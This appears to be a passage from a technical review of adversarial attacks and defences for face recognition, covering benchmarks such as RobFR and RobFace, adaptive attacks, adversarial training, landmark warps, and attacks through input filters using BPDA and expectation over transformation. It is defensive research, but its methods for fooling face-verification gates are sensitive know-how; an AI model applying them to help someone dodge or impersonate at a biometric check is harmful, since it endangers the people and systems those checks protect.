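If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first belongs to the correct class, the DLR loss is $-(10 - 6)/(10 - 2) = -0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the probability of the correct class practically 1 and flattens the usual classification loss, but the DLR loss stays at −0.5.

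AutoAttack assumes a classifier with several scores, a pixel norm and, in its standard version, a deterministic model. A verification system has one distance and two answers, so it lacks the third score that the DLR loss needs in its denominator. The evaluator can replace both the DLR and cross-entropy losses with the margin $\tau - D$ for dodging, or $D - \tau$ for impersonation. This margin needs no rescaling, because $D$ between embeddings of length one lies between 0 and 4. FAB must search for the surface $D = \tau$ instead of a class boundary, and Square Attack can use $D$ as its score.

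On a classifier, the standard version also aims at several wrong classes in turn, which sends the search in different directions. The conversion loses this variety because a dodging attack on a genuine pair has only one wrong answer to aim for. An evaluator could restore the variety by aiming at the embeddings of several strangers, one after another, and stopping as soon as the face no longer matches its owner.

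For warps, the search also has to adjust landmark positions, keep them within a displacement budget, and compute gradients through the alignment step. Random movements of a landmark or region should replace random squares of noise. FAB would need a new way to find the nearest successful warp, because the image doesn't change in proportion to the displacement.

Interpolation also produces gradients that reflect only what lies about one pixel away. Suppose a row of pixels has values 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, and a pixel in the warped image currently copies the first. Its gradient with respect to a rightward displacement is the difference between the first two values, which is zero, although a displacement of three pixels would change it to 0.8. A real warp moves many pixels at once, so the total gradient is rarely zero, but it is still just as local. Larger trial movements and restarts from random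 warps would therefore be worth adding even for an undefended model.

### A fixed set of attacked faces

RobFace, Zhang and Sun's test suite, tests models on stored attacked photographs instead of searching for new attacks on each one. The photographs cover eight kinds of change, including pixel noise, glasses, masks, age and pose, and the score is how often the model still gives the right answer. To make the glasses set, Zhang and Sun used a single ArcFace model to generate about 600,000 candidates from 6,000 pairs of faces. They then used a genetic algorithm to select 2,334 candidates, so that scores on the set would track the robust accuracy measured with PGD on five models.

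Such a test is fast and repeatable. For FaceNet, it took an average of 25 seconds per kind of change, compared with almost three hours for PGD. Two laboratories can run the same images, and neither needs access to a model's weights. Across nine models, correlations between the suite's scores and the PGD results ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 depending on the kind of change, although the nine include the five models used to choose the images.

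Even when the correlation is high, a fixed suite can be a poor guide to how often an attacker would succeed. If three models have robust accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% under PGD, and 60%, 70% and 80% under the suite, the suite ranks them correctly and the correlation is perfect, but every score is 40 points too high.

A new defence makes this worse, because nobody designed the stored images to get past it. If the defence happens to remove the patterns that the ArcFace model produced, the score rises, even if a small change to the attack would make it succeed again. Zhang and Sun showed how much fine-tuning a model on the suite itself can inflate its score. Their model's score on the glasses test rose from 0 to 0.98, but it scored 0.52 on a set chosen with a new random seed.

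They attribute the remaining gain to adversarial training, which is plausible, since the model had learned from attacked faces. But a new seed changes only which images are selected, not how the glasses were made, so 0.52 may still overstate the defence. A white-box attack on the fine-tuned model would be a better test.

Unlike a white-box attack, stored faces don't depend on the tested model's gradients, so gradient masking can't disable them. If a defended model does worse on RobFace than under PGD with the same photographs and budget, the PGD result overstates the model's robustness. This makes the suite a quick transfer check, but a good score on it is weak evidence of protection.

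### Attacks designed for the defence

Researchers design an adaptive attack after the defence exists, unlike AutoAttack and RobFace, and they start by asking why existing attacks might fail. Carlini and colleagues consider the adaptive attack the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. They argue that standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because researchers developed both against earlier defences. They also see no justification for testing only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since surviving that test is the bare minimum.

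Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep secrets from the attacker if they are easy to replace and can't be extracted by querying the system. For example, the system can make new random choices for each photograph, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker can find it by comparing an actual output with the expected one, and then subtract it.

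The attack must also respect the defence's stated limits. If a developer claims robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, an attack that succeeds by warping the image shows that the claim is of limited use but doesn't refute it. Face recognition papers often report a success rate without saying which attacks and budgets the defence should withstand, which makes it hard to judge whether the attack stayed within those limits.

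Evaluators often fail to break a weak defence even when they try to adapt their attacks to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Because AutoAttack is automated, a high robust accuracy against it is only a reason to start designing a better attack. A low one is conclusive, because the attack has found images that fool the model.

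*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks then break them. It lists adversarial training among the defences that still withstand adaptive evaluation, though the training reduces accuracy and gives little protection against other kinds of attack.

### Can AI agents do the adapting?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the field has moved on to harder problems before solving the simplest one, defending against small changes to pixels. They focus on language models, where an attack's goals are less clearly defined and its success is harder to measure. Semantic attacks on faces pose a similar difficulty, because an evaluator must first decide when an edited photograph still shows the same person.

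If adaptive attacks need an expert for every defence, most defences will never be tested properly. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) therefore built *AutoAdvExBench*, which measures whether AI agents can break published defences by working with their code. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those with real research code. An agent with a stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%). Success on the exercises was therefore a poor guide to success on real research code.

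These figures come from early 2025 models, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so a rerun would probably give higher success rates. Even an agent with a 21% success rate is useful, because an evaluator can check any adversarial image it finds within the budget by running the defended system. When such an agent finds nothing, the most likely explanation is still that the agent failed.

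## Adversarial training

Adversarial training has held up better against adaptive attacks than most defences, but it protects mainly against attacks similar to those used in training. Face models trained on pixel noise withstand several times as much of it as undefended models. In tests from 2018, however, warping the facial landmarks fooled such models more than half the time. Later tests with patches and semantic edits mostly show the same pattern.

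### The min-max objective

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. An attack looks for the change to each training image that raises the model's loss most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Yang and colleagues write this for face models as

$$\min_{\omega, W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\omega(x_i + \eta_i),\, y_i,\, W\big)$$

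Here $x_i$ is one of $n$ training photographs, $y_i$ is the person it shows, $\eta_i$ is the change, and $\omega$ stands for the weights of the network that computes the embedding. $W$ contains one vector for each person in the training set, and the loss $L$ is low when the embedding is much closer to the right person's vector than to any other. PGD carries out the inner search. With nine steps, it computes nine gradients per image before the gradient used to update the weights, so training takes roughly ten times as long.

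Attacks on an ordinary classifier target the same class scores in training and in use. An open-set face model needs $W$ only during training. Its developers then discard $W$, and the gate compares the similarity between two embeddings with a threshold. Suppose the training attack lowers the similarity between Ana's photograph and Ana's vector from 0.80 to 0.40, while every other vector stays at 0.10 or below. The classifier still identifies her with high confidence, so training does little to correct the drop. But if her passport embedding lies close to her vector, a gate with a threshold of 0.45 would reject her.

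Zhong and Deng (2019), in *Adversarial Learning with Margin-based Triplet Embedding Regularization*, also doubt that training on labels suits open-set models, because the training set can contain around a million people. They attack the embedding directly. Their inner search changes a photograph $x$ so that its embedding approaches that of $x^t$, a photograph of someone else, and training then adds the penalty

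$$\max\big(0,\; m + \|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|_2^2 - \|f(x+\eta) - f(x^t)\|_2^2\big)$$

The penalty is zero when the changed photograph is closer to its original than to the stranger by at least the margin $m$. With $m = 0.2$ and squared distances of 0.9 to the original and 0.6 to the stranger, the penalty is 0.5.

### Protection against pixel attacks, and its price

RobFR, published in 2020 and revised in 2021, was the early benchmark for adversarially trained face models and includes six of them. Yang and colleagues trained the basic version on CASIA-WebFace photographs, using attacks made in nine PGD steps that changed each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 grey levels. Another model uses TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the model's outputs for the clean and attacked versions differ.

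Under BIM dodging, the median minimum perturbation was between 1.1 and 1.8 grey levels for the 15 undefended models and between 9.8 and 10.6 for the six adversarially trained models. The table compares median perturbations for dodging, in grey levels, for two pairs of models that share a 50-layer network and a loss function.

| Model | Clean accuracy | BIM, largest change to a pixel value | BIM, root-mean-square change | C&W, root-mean-square change |
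|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, undefended | 99.7% | 1.72 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| ArcFace, adversarially trained | 87.7% | 9.89 | 2.16 | 1.86 |
| CosFace, undefended | 99.7% | 1.78 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CosFace, adversarially trained | 86.2% | 9.83 | 2.30 | 1.96 |

The gain from adversarial training depends on how the test limits the attack. Training limited the largest change to any pixel value, and when the test did the same, the trained ArcFace model withstood changes 5.8 times as large as the undefended model did. When the test instead limited the root-mean-square change, which let the attack concentrate on a few important pixels, the gain was only 2.5 times with BIM and 2.3 times with C&W. So even among pixel attacks, protection was weaker against a kind of change not used in training.

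Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from between 98.2% and 99.7% to between 85.0% and 91.3%. On a test set that is easy for most modern systems, ArcFace's error rate rose about 40-fold, from 0.3% to 12.3% of pairs, which is too high for any border agency to use at a gate.

Training also reversed which attack was easier. Under C&W, impersonation took a larger change to the image than dodging on all six trained models, but a smaller one on 14 of the 15 undefended models. A stricter threshold would have the same effect, so if training changed the threshold that gives the best accuracy, part of the reversal comes from that change.

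*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) retested trained models from RobFR at a false match rate of 0.001. ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by querying the system many times, succeeded in less than 4% of cases. This is only weak evidence of how well a white-box attacker would do, since that attacker can compute the gradients exactly.

Zhong and Deng report a much smaller loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned ArcFace models for at most three passes over the training data. The accuracy of the model trained on CASIA-WebFace stayed at 99.5% on LFW and fell from 95.6% to 94.8% on a harder collection of YouTube videos. They also used all 13,233 LFW photographs to impersonate five people, at a false match rate of 0.001 and with changes to the images limited to 10 grey levels. An iterative attack on the embedding succeeded 100% of the time before fine-tuning and 27.4% after.

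Their new penalty is probably not what preserved the accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on attacked images kept 99.4% accuracy on LFW, although the attack still succeeded 49.5% of the time. Starting from an already trained model may matter more. Their robustness figures are hard to compare with RobFR's because their attack took about 12 steps instead of 20, they fixed the false match rate, and they didn't test dodging attacks. Kilany and Mahfouz still say that adversarial training commonly reduces accuracy on unattacked images, though they list newer variants that lessen the loss.

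In the same experiment, a weak attack made the trained models look more robust than they were. At a limit of 10 grey levels, an attack with one large step succeeded 2.0% of the time on the fine-tuned CASIA-WebFace model, while the iterative attack succeeded 27.4% of the time. On a model trained on images of 85,164 people, the rates were 4.1% and 61.4%.

### Warps against pixel-trained classifiers

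Dabouei and colleagues tested whether training on pixel attacks also protects against warps. They applied three versions of adversarial training to a FaceNet classifier. The first trains on FGSM images, the second trains on PGD images, and the third, ensemble adversarial training, adds single-step attack images made on other models. Xiao and colleagues had already tried stAdv against the same three defences on digits and objects.

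The table gives each attack's success rate on the defended classifiers. For the geometric attacks, the number in brackets is that rate as a share of the attack's success rate without the defence.

| Images used in training | FGSM | stAdv | FLM | GFLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.12% | 36.96% (37.3%) | 54.79% (54.9%) | 62.03% (62.1%) |
| Single-step, from several models | 16.27% | 33.80% (34.1%) | 53.59% (53.7%) | 61.84% (61.9%) |
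| PGD | 18.95% | 39.15% (39.5%) | 55.65% (55.7%) | 67.43% (67.5%) |

The two numbers are almost the same because all three geometric attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time without a defence. FGSM has no number in brackets because the paper doesn't give its undefended success rate. If that rate was 99%, FGSM lost about four fifths of its success. If FGSM used a small step and succeeded only 50% of the time without a defence, it kept 38% of its success on the PGD-trained classifier, about the same share as stAdv.

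The four attacks rank in the same order in every row, but this is weak evidence that warps get past pixel training more easily than noise does, because the only noise attack in the table is FGSM, the weakest of the standard ones. A model trained on single-step attacks like FGSM can learn to defeat them without becoming robust. In an extreme case that Zhong and Deng saw on handwritten digits, a network trained on FGSM images was right 99.9% of the time under FGSM, slightly more often than on clean images, but 3.1% of the time under BIM with the same limit. Dabouei and colleagues report no multi-step pixel attack on their defended classifiers. PGD might have succeeded as often as GFLM, in which case warps appear stronger only because they were compared with a weak noise attack.

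The paper doesn't report the defended classifiers' clean accuracy either. If they made more mistakes on ordinary photographs, and those mistakes are counted as successful attacks, every number in the table is too high. Suppose the PGD-trained classifier misnamed 10% of clean photographs and no attack corrected a mistake. The success rate among faces it had named correctly would then be $(18.95 - 10)/90 = 9.9\%$ for FGSM and $(67.43 - 10)/90 = 63.8\%$ for GFLM. FGSM's rate would roughly halve while GFLM's would hardly change, so correcting for clean errors would make warps look even stronger relative to noise.

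PGD training is usually the strongest of the three defences against pixel attacks, yet the last row shows that all three geometric attacks succeeded most often against it. Lower clean accuracy might explain this too, because more mistakes on clean photographs would raise all the PGD-trained classifier's attack success rates. The differences between rows could also be due to chance, because the paper doesn't give the number of photographs attacked.

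The budget of the training attacks and the step size of FGSM in the test are also missing. A classifier trained on changes of one grey level would learn little from them, so warps would still fool it. FGSM would look weak if its step was much smaller in the test than in training.

### Why an unlimited warp can fail

GFLM has no limit on how far it moves the landmarks, but it failed on between 33% and 38% of faces. Since it could have shrunk the nose to a point or slid the mouth over the eyes, it must have missed warps that would have succeeded or stopped too soon.

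Even without a defence, GFLM's search failed on half the faces when it could move only the jaw. One cause may be that it fits a single scaling and shift to each region. If half the nose landmarks move left and the other half right in an irregular pattern, the movements can nearly cancel out in the fit, so the nose hardly moves.

Adversarial training could make the search harder in two ways. It might make the correct person's score less sensitive to landmark positions, which would be real protection. Or it might only flatten the loss around the original photograph, so that the signed steps point in poor directions. Running the attack with more steps, random starting warps and larger movements would help distinguish the two. If the protection is real, the attack would need a larger displacement to succeed, however long it runs.

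The failures make the defences look stronger than they are against unlimited warps, but the lack of a limit makes them look weaker than they may be against warps that a viewer would accept. GFLM probably needed more steps on the defended classifiers than on the undefended one, so some of its successful faces may have been badly distorted. Plotting success against displacement would remove both problems by showing how far the features had to move.

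Dabouei and colleagues say GFLM leads FLM by 7 to 12 points because it preserves natural facial structure, but FLM's penalty on movement could also explain this lead. Running FLM without the penalty would separate the two explanations.

### Important landmarks or the wrong training images

Dabouei and colleagues mainly attribute the success of their attacks to moving facial landmarks, which carry much of the identifying information the model depends on. They also point out that the defended classifiers were trained on pixel attacks, so the attacks may have succeeded simply because the classifiers had never seen a warped face with its correct label.

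The importance of landmarks explains well why an undefended classifier is vulnerable, since moving the nose alone fooled it more than 80% of the time. It explains less convincingly why adversarial training failed to help, because pixel attacks can also change the area around the nose and eyes, and training made the classifiers more resistant to some of those changes.

Against the defended classifiers, stAdv's success rate was 15 to 20 percentage points lower than FLM's. stAdv can move every pixel, including those at the landmarks, so it could reproduce any warp that FLM can make. Its lower success must therefore come from its smoothness penalty or its search, which makes the comparison weaker evidence for the landmark explanation than it seems.

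The two explanations predict different results for other kinds of training. If the importance of landmarks is the main factor, attacks on the centre of the face should stay strong whatever the training images. If the main factor is instead the mismatch between training and test attacks, training should protect best against the attacks that most resemble its images. Studies of training on patches and on semantic edits test the second prediction, though neither kind of training used warps.

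### Training on patches

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) introduced defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), a form of adversarial training designed for attacks that use glasses or stickers. During training, DOA selects a position for a rectangle on the face, then fills the rectangle with a pattern that raises the model's loss. The model learns to identify the person correctly despite the pattern.

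In 2021, Tong and colleagues retrained five closed-set classifiers with DOA and ran dodging attacks with glasses, stickers and face masks. Before retraining, glasses fooled VGGFace on 99 of 100 photographs and stickers on 98. Afterwards, it identified more than 70% of the photographs correctly under either attack. Masks had fooled every classifier on at least 99 photographs before retraining, and they still succeeded more than 70% of the time against four of the five afterwards, including VGGFace.

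Unlike the training patches, a mask covers the lower half of the face, and its pattern is a coarse grid of 16 by 8 colours instead of fine pixel detail. Glasses and stickers have the same fine detail as the patches. For VGGFace, then, protection carried over only to attacks that resembled the training patches.

FaceNet showed the opposite pattern. DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24%, but was much less effective against glasses and stickers. With 100 photographs, the Wilson interval for the 24% runs from 17% to 33%, so chance can't explain the drop. Training on patches therefore didn't simply teach FaceNet to resist attacks that look like patches to a person. Resemblance between training and test attacks is an unreliable guide to how well the defence will work unless it is measured by how the model processes them.

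The 24% could also be low because the white-box attack failed to find masks that would have worked. Masks made on other models, without any knowledge of FaceNet, had fooled the undefended version on 30 of the 100 photographs. If those masks still fooled the retrained version on 30, the white-box attack would have missed some photographs on which a cruder attack succeeded, and the retraining would have protected FaceNet less than it seemed.

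### Training on semantic edits

*StyleAT* (2026) presents a defence of the same name that uses BoundStyle's edits as training images. It fine-tunes a trained network for eight passes over 52,269 pairs of photographs, which took four days on eight graphics processors. Each batch passes through three branches. The first uses clean photographs to preserve ordinary accuracy, the second edits each photograph with BoundStyle, and the third adds PGD noise of up to 24 grey levels to the edited photograph.

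To make this affordable, the training version of BoundStyle takes three steps instead of 30, and PGD takes two. Each branch uses a loss on similarities,

$$\max\big(0,\; s(n, a) - s(p, a) + \mu\big)$$

where $a$ is the photograph (edited or noisy in the second and third branches), $p$ is another photograph of the same person, $n$ is the most similar photograph of anyone else in the batch, and $\mu$ is a small margin. Like Zhong and Deng's penalty, it works on embeddings and needs no list of names.

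The table shows how many percentage points the training added to robust accuracy in the white-box test. RepVGG is another convolutional network.

| Attack | Budget | ResNet, LFW | RepVGG, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face | RepVGG, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| BoundStyle | 1.5 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
| BoundStyle | 2 | 13.5 | 15.3 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| BoundStyle | 3 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
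| DiffPrivate | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| DiffPrivate | 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| DiffPrivate | 3 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 14.8 | 19.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| DiffPrivate | 5 | 12.5 | 20.9 | 5.1 | 8.4 |
| DiffPrivate | 6 | 13.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 |

Every entry is positive, and clean accuracy hardly changed. On LFW, it rose from 99.1% to 99.5% for both networks. On VGG-Face, ResNet stayed at 100% and RepVGG lost 0.6 points. Unlike RobFR's models, these networks could plausibly replace the originals, at least on photographs as easy as LFW's.

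Adversarial training appears to help most at medium budgets, partly because there are few failures to prevent at small ones. On LFW, it cut ResNet's failure rate under BoundStyle from 6.5% to 2.3% at a budget of 1, from 29.2% to 15.7% at 2, and from 60.5% to 49.3% at 3. The share of failures it prevented therefore fell from 65% to 46% to 19% as the budget grew.

The gain looks more modest when expressed as budget. The trained ResNet kept 84.3% accuracy at a budget of 2, about what the undefended one kept at 1.5. The gain was even smaller at the median, the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%. The undefended model reached that point at about 2.7, by linear interpolation, and the trained one was still at 50.7% at a budget of 3. Pixel training in RobFR multiplied the median budget by almost six, though only for pixel noise. A gain of that size isn't possible for semantic edits, because people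 stop recognising the face at much smaller budgets.

On VGG-Face, the gains nearly vanish at the largest budgets. ResNet's 0.7-point gain under BoundStyle and the 0.7-point gain under DiffPrivate each amount to one pair out of 156. At those budgets, the photographs may have changed too much for any model to match. The smaller-budget gains are encouraging because they are consistently in the same direction, but they all come from the same pairs and the same two networks, so they don't count as 20 separate confirmations.

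### Where the protection against DiffPrivate comes from

*StyleAT* presents the gains against DiffPrivate as generalisation because that attack was not used in training. Its other results on ResNet and LFW suggest that much of the gain came from the training noise. These include results for a DOA model trained only on patches and for a version of StyleAT without the PGD branch.

| Model | BoundStyle, 2 | BoundStyle, 3 | DiffPrivate, 4 | DiffPrivate, 5 | DiffPrivate, 6 |
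|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70.8% | 39.5% | 71.8% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| DOA | 69.4% | 35.4% | 85.6% | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| StyleAT without PGD noise | 83.8% | 51.9% | 79.6% | 46.3% | 38.0% |
| StyleAT | 84.3% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 54.2% | 47.2% |

At DiffPrivate's largest budget, training on semantic edits alone added only 4.2 points, compared with 13.4 for the full StyleAT method. DOA, which doesn't train on semantic edits, did as well as the full StyleAT at budgets of 4 and 5. Against BoundStyle, whose edits contain little or no adversarial noise, DOA didn't help ResNet at either budget in the table. At the largest budget, it lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 6 points for both networks on both datasets.

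These results fit the mismatch explanation well. Training on fine pixel patterns protects against the fine noise in DiffPrivate, and training on semantic edits protects against BoundStyle. Some protection also transfers, since the version without noise still gained 4 to 8 points against DiffPrivate. The smaller gaps are uncertain because the test set is small and a second training run with different random choices might change them.

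The landmark explanation has less support. BoundStyle's main edits include changes to nose shape and face width, which alter the geometry that Dabouei and colleagues consider decisive. Training on such edits helped considerably, at least when the edits were small enough for many viewers to recognise the person. A model can apparently learn to tolerate some movement of important features without losing accuracy on clean photographs.

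### Harder to fool or slower to fool

Adversarial training adds no rounding or randomness that would block gradients, so a white-box attacker can usually run the ordinary attack on the trained model. However, the attack may need more steps to succeed. *StyleAT* chose 30 steps for BoundStyle and 70 for DiffPrivate because more steps made little difference in tests on the undefended ResNet, but those numbers might be too low for the adversarially trained model.

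Adversarial training raised robust accuracy against DiffPrivate at a budget of 5 by 12.5 points, but most of this gain could come from slowing the attack. On the undefended ResNet, the last 20 of the attack's 70 steps lowered robust accuracy by 10.2 points. If training only slowed the attack, so that 70 steps achieved what 50 used to, measured accuracy would rise by 10.2 points without any lasting protection.

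The gain against BoundStyle is harder to explain this way. At its largest budget, the attack left the undefended ResNet at 51.2% after three steps and the adversarially trained one at 50.7% after 30. For the explanation to hold, training would have had to slow the search about tenfold. Running both attacks on the adversarially trained models for several hundred steps would settle the question and take a small fraction of the compute used for training.

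Attacks made on the undefended model exaggerate the trained model's protection much more. On LFW at DiffPrivate's largest budget, the trained RepVGG kept 88.9% accuracy against images made to attack the undefended RepVGG. Its accuracy was 50.0% in the white-box test, where the attacker used the trained model's own gradients. The undefended model scored 38.0%, so the gain is 50.9 points in the first test and 12.0 in the second. *StyleAT* reports both results, but its introduction quotes gains of up to 46.3 points against DiffPrivate, more than twice the largest white-box gain.

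*StyleAT* also does not test impersonation. Its training edits could be as large as those at BoundStyle's largest budget, where only a third of viewers still saw the same person. The model therefore learns to match some pairs that most people would call strangers. A threshold set at a false match rate of 0.01 on clean photographs limits accidental matches, but the trained model might still be more likely than one without this training to accept someone who edits their face to resemble a victim. The loss pushes away the most similar stranger in each batch, which works against this. Zhong and Deng's test covers impersonation but not dodging.

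### No face model trained on warps

Nobody seems to have published a face model trained on FLM, GFLM or stAdv. The closest work is *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019), which combines spatial and pixel attacks on general images. It describes models trained only on pixel changes as less robust to spatial attacks, and criticises stAdv for not directly limiting the amount of deformation. Its own spatial attack has an explicit budget, which is necessary for both training and testing.

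For landmarks, the objective would be

$$\min_{\omega, W}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{d(\Delta_i) \le \delta} L\big(f_\omega(T(x_i, \Delta_i)),\, y_i,\, W\big)$$

where $T$ warps the photograph by the landmark displacements $\Delta_i$, and $d$ is the displacement that remains after alignment. The budget $\delta$ replaces the limit on pixel changes.

Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid the experiment. At the speeds that Dabouei and colleagues measured on one graphics card in 2018, attacking each of the 494,000 photographs in CASIA-WebFace once would take 17 hours with FLM, 35 hours with GFLM and 155 days with stAdv. The attacks would slow down as the model improved, but *StyleAT* trained each of its networks for four days on eight newer cards.

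A useful experiment would train one model on pixel noise, one on warps and one on both, then attack each with PGD and with warps under a fixed displacement. If the mismatch between training and attack is the main problem, the warp-trained model should withstand warps much better than the noise-trained model but do worse against PGD. If both of these models fail against warps that viewers barely notice, the importance of landmarks is the better explanation.

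The choice of $\delta$ would need care because two people's noses may differ in width by only a few per cent. A model trained to ignore larger changes would lose information it needs to tell them apart. Its accuracy on similar-looking people, such as siblings, would probably fall before its accuracy on LFW did.

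## Input transformations and purification

Adversarial training takes days of computing and can reduce accuracy. Input transformations, or filters, are easy to add and do not change the recognition model. A filter can sharply reduce the success of an attacker who ignores it, but one who accounts for the filter when searching for an adversarial image usually recovers much of that success.

### What each transformation removes

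JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from flat to finely chequered. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step size, with the largest steps for fine patterns, which viewers notice least. Suppose the step for one fine pattern is 40 and an attack raises the pattern's strength from 3 to 15. JPEG rounds both values to 0, which removes the change. But if the attack raises the strength from 15 to 21, the rounded value goes from 0 to 40, so JPEG makes the change almost seven times as large. *MAPE* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes JPEG as a defence against attacks with small budgets.

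Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels, for example from 256 to 16. Smoothing filters combine each pixel with its neighbours. Gaussian blur takes a weighted average, a median filter takes the middle value, and a bilateral filter averages only neighbours of similar brightness, which keeps edges sharp. Total variation minimisation finds an image that stays close to the original but varies less from pixel to pixel.

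Random resizing and padding slightly changes the size of the photograph and adds a blank border on each side, choosing the new size and border widths at random for every photograph. Noise tuned to particular pixel positions then reaches the network slightly out of place.

DiffPure is a purification method, meaning that it uses a generative model to rebuild the image. It starts by drowning the attack in random noise:

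$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x^{adv} + \sqrt{1-a}\,z$$

Here $z$ is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $a$ sets how much of the photograph remains. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and $a = 0.9$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, while an attack of 8 grey levels contributes only 0.06. A diffusion model trained on ordinary images then removes the noise step by step and, ideally, the attack with it. A smaller $a$ hides more of the attack, but also more of the detail that distinguishes one face from another. The diffusion model fills in the missing detail with plausible detail that may not match the person in the photograph.

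### Why a warp should survive

Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies a stripe pattern that repeats every $P$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the blur keeps less than 1% of a pattern that repeats every 2 pixels, 29% of one that repeats every 4 pixels, and 95% of one that repeats every 20 pixels. It therefore removes noise that alternates from pixel to pixel but barely affects gradual changes across the image.

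If a warp $W$ is smooth, blurring the warped photograph gives almost the same picture as warping a blurred one:

$$B(W(x)) \approx W(B(x))$$

If an attacker warps a photograph to move the nose by three pixels, blurring softens the nose but leaves it out of place. The difference between the original and warped photographs contains fine detail, because moving an edge leaves a sharp line, but blurring softens that line without moving the edge back. JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction also leave features where they are. Random resizing moves the whole face together, so the nose stays displaced relative to the eyes.

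DiffPure might do more, since its model has learned what ordinary images look like and could move back a nose that sits implausibly far to one side. But an attack such as GFLM, which only scales and shifts whole features, can produce a natural-looking face, and the diffusion model would probably leave the warp in place. *StyleAT* credits DiffPure with helping against spatial attacks. Dabouei and colleagues tested their landmark warps only against adversarial training, so their results don't cover filters.

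### Attacking through the filter

A white-box attacker wants to know how each pixel of the submitted photograph affects the distance after the filter $T$. By the chain rule, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x D(T(x), x^r) = J_T^\top\, \nabla_z D(z, x^r)\big|_{z = T(x)}$$

where $J_T$ contains the derivatives of the filter. For a filter that rounds, these are zero almost everywhere, which causes gradient masking. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real filter when it computes the distance, but replaces $J_T$ with the derivatives of a smooth stand-in. Because a useful filter returns an image close to the one it received, the simplest stand-in does nothing at all. The attacker then computes the gradient at the filtered image and applies it directly to the unfiltered one.

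A filter that rounds pixel values to 16 levels, 17 apart, changes a pixel value of 100 to 102. The filter's true gradient there is zero, but if the attacker wants a darker pixel, BPDA still provides a gradient for lowering the value. Once the input reaches 93, the filtered value drops to 85, so lowering the input by 7 lowers the output by 17.

A simple calculation shows that such rounding protects little. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by 4 levels and the original values are spread evenly. Then 4 in every 17 pixels can cross a rounding boundary in the desired direction, and each of them moves by 17 levels, so the average change after filtering is still 4. If the network responds roughly linearly, the attack is as strong as it would be without rounding. If the limit is instead on the root-mean-square change, rounding can help the attacker, who can change only the 1 pixel in 17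 that is a single level from a boundary. On a linear network, this has the same effect as changing every pixel by one level without rounding, but requires only about a quarter of the root-mean-square change.

Random filters call for expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over $K$ draws:

$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x D(T_k(x), x^r)$$

The random error in $g$ falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so nine draws cut it to a third. The evaluator should then measure success on fresh draws, because an image may work only on the draws used in the search.

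To attack through JPEG compression or bit-depth reduction, an attacker only has to replace the transformation with a differentiable stand-in when computing gradients. Random resizing and padding are already differentiable, so the attacker only has to average gradients over many random draws. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues used these two techniques on photographs of objects. They reduced accuracy to 0% when the defence was random resizing and padding, and also when it was the strongest of a group of filters that included JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction.

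DiffPure is random, and its gradients take a lot of compute because an attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step. With 100 denoising steps, 20 attack steps and 10 random draws per attack step, attacking a single image takes 20,000 forward passes through the diffusion model and as many backward passes. An evaluator who reduces these numbers to save time may report protection that is due only to the weaker attack.

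### Three filters in RobFR

Yang and colleagues tested three transformations alongside adversarial training. The table gives the median root-mean-square change needed for dodging, in grey levels. MIM is BIM with momentum.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | BIM | MIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 models) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.58–0.91 | 0.62–0.98 | 0.54–0.85 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 0.75 |
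| Bit-depth reduction | 99.6% | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 2.05 | 2.28 | 1.86 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.37 | 2.70 | 2.06 |

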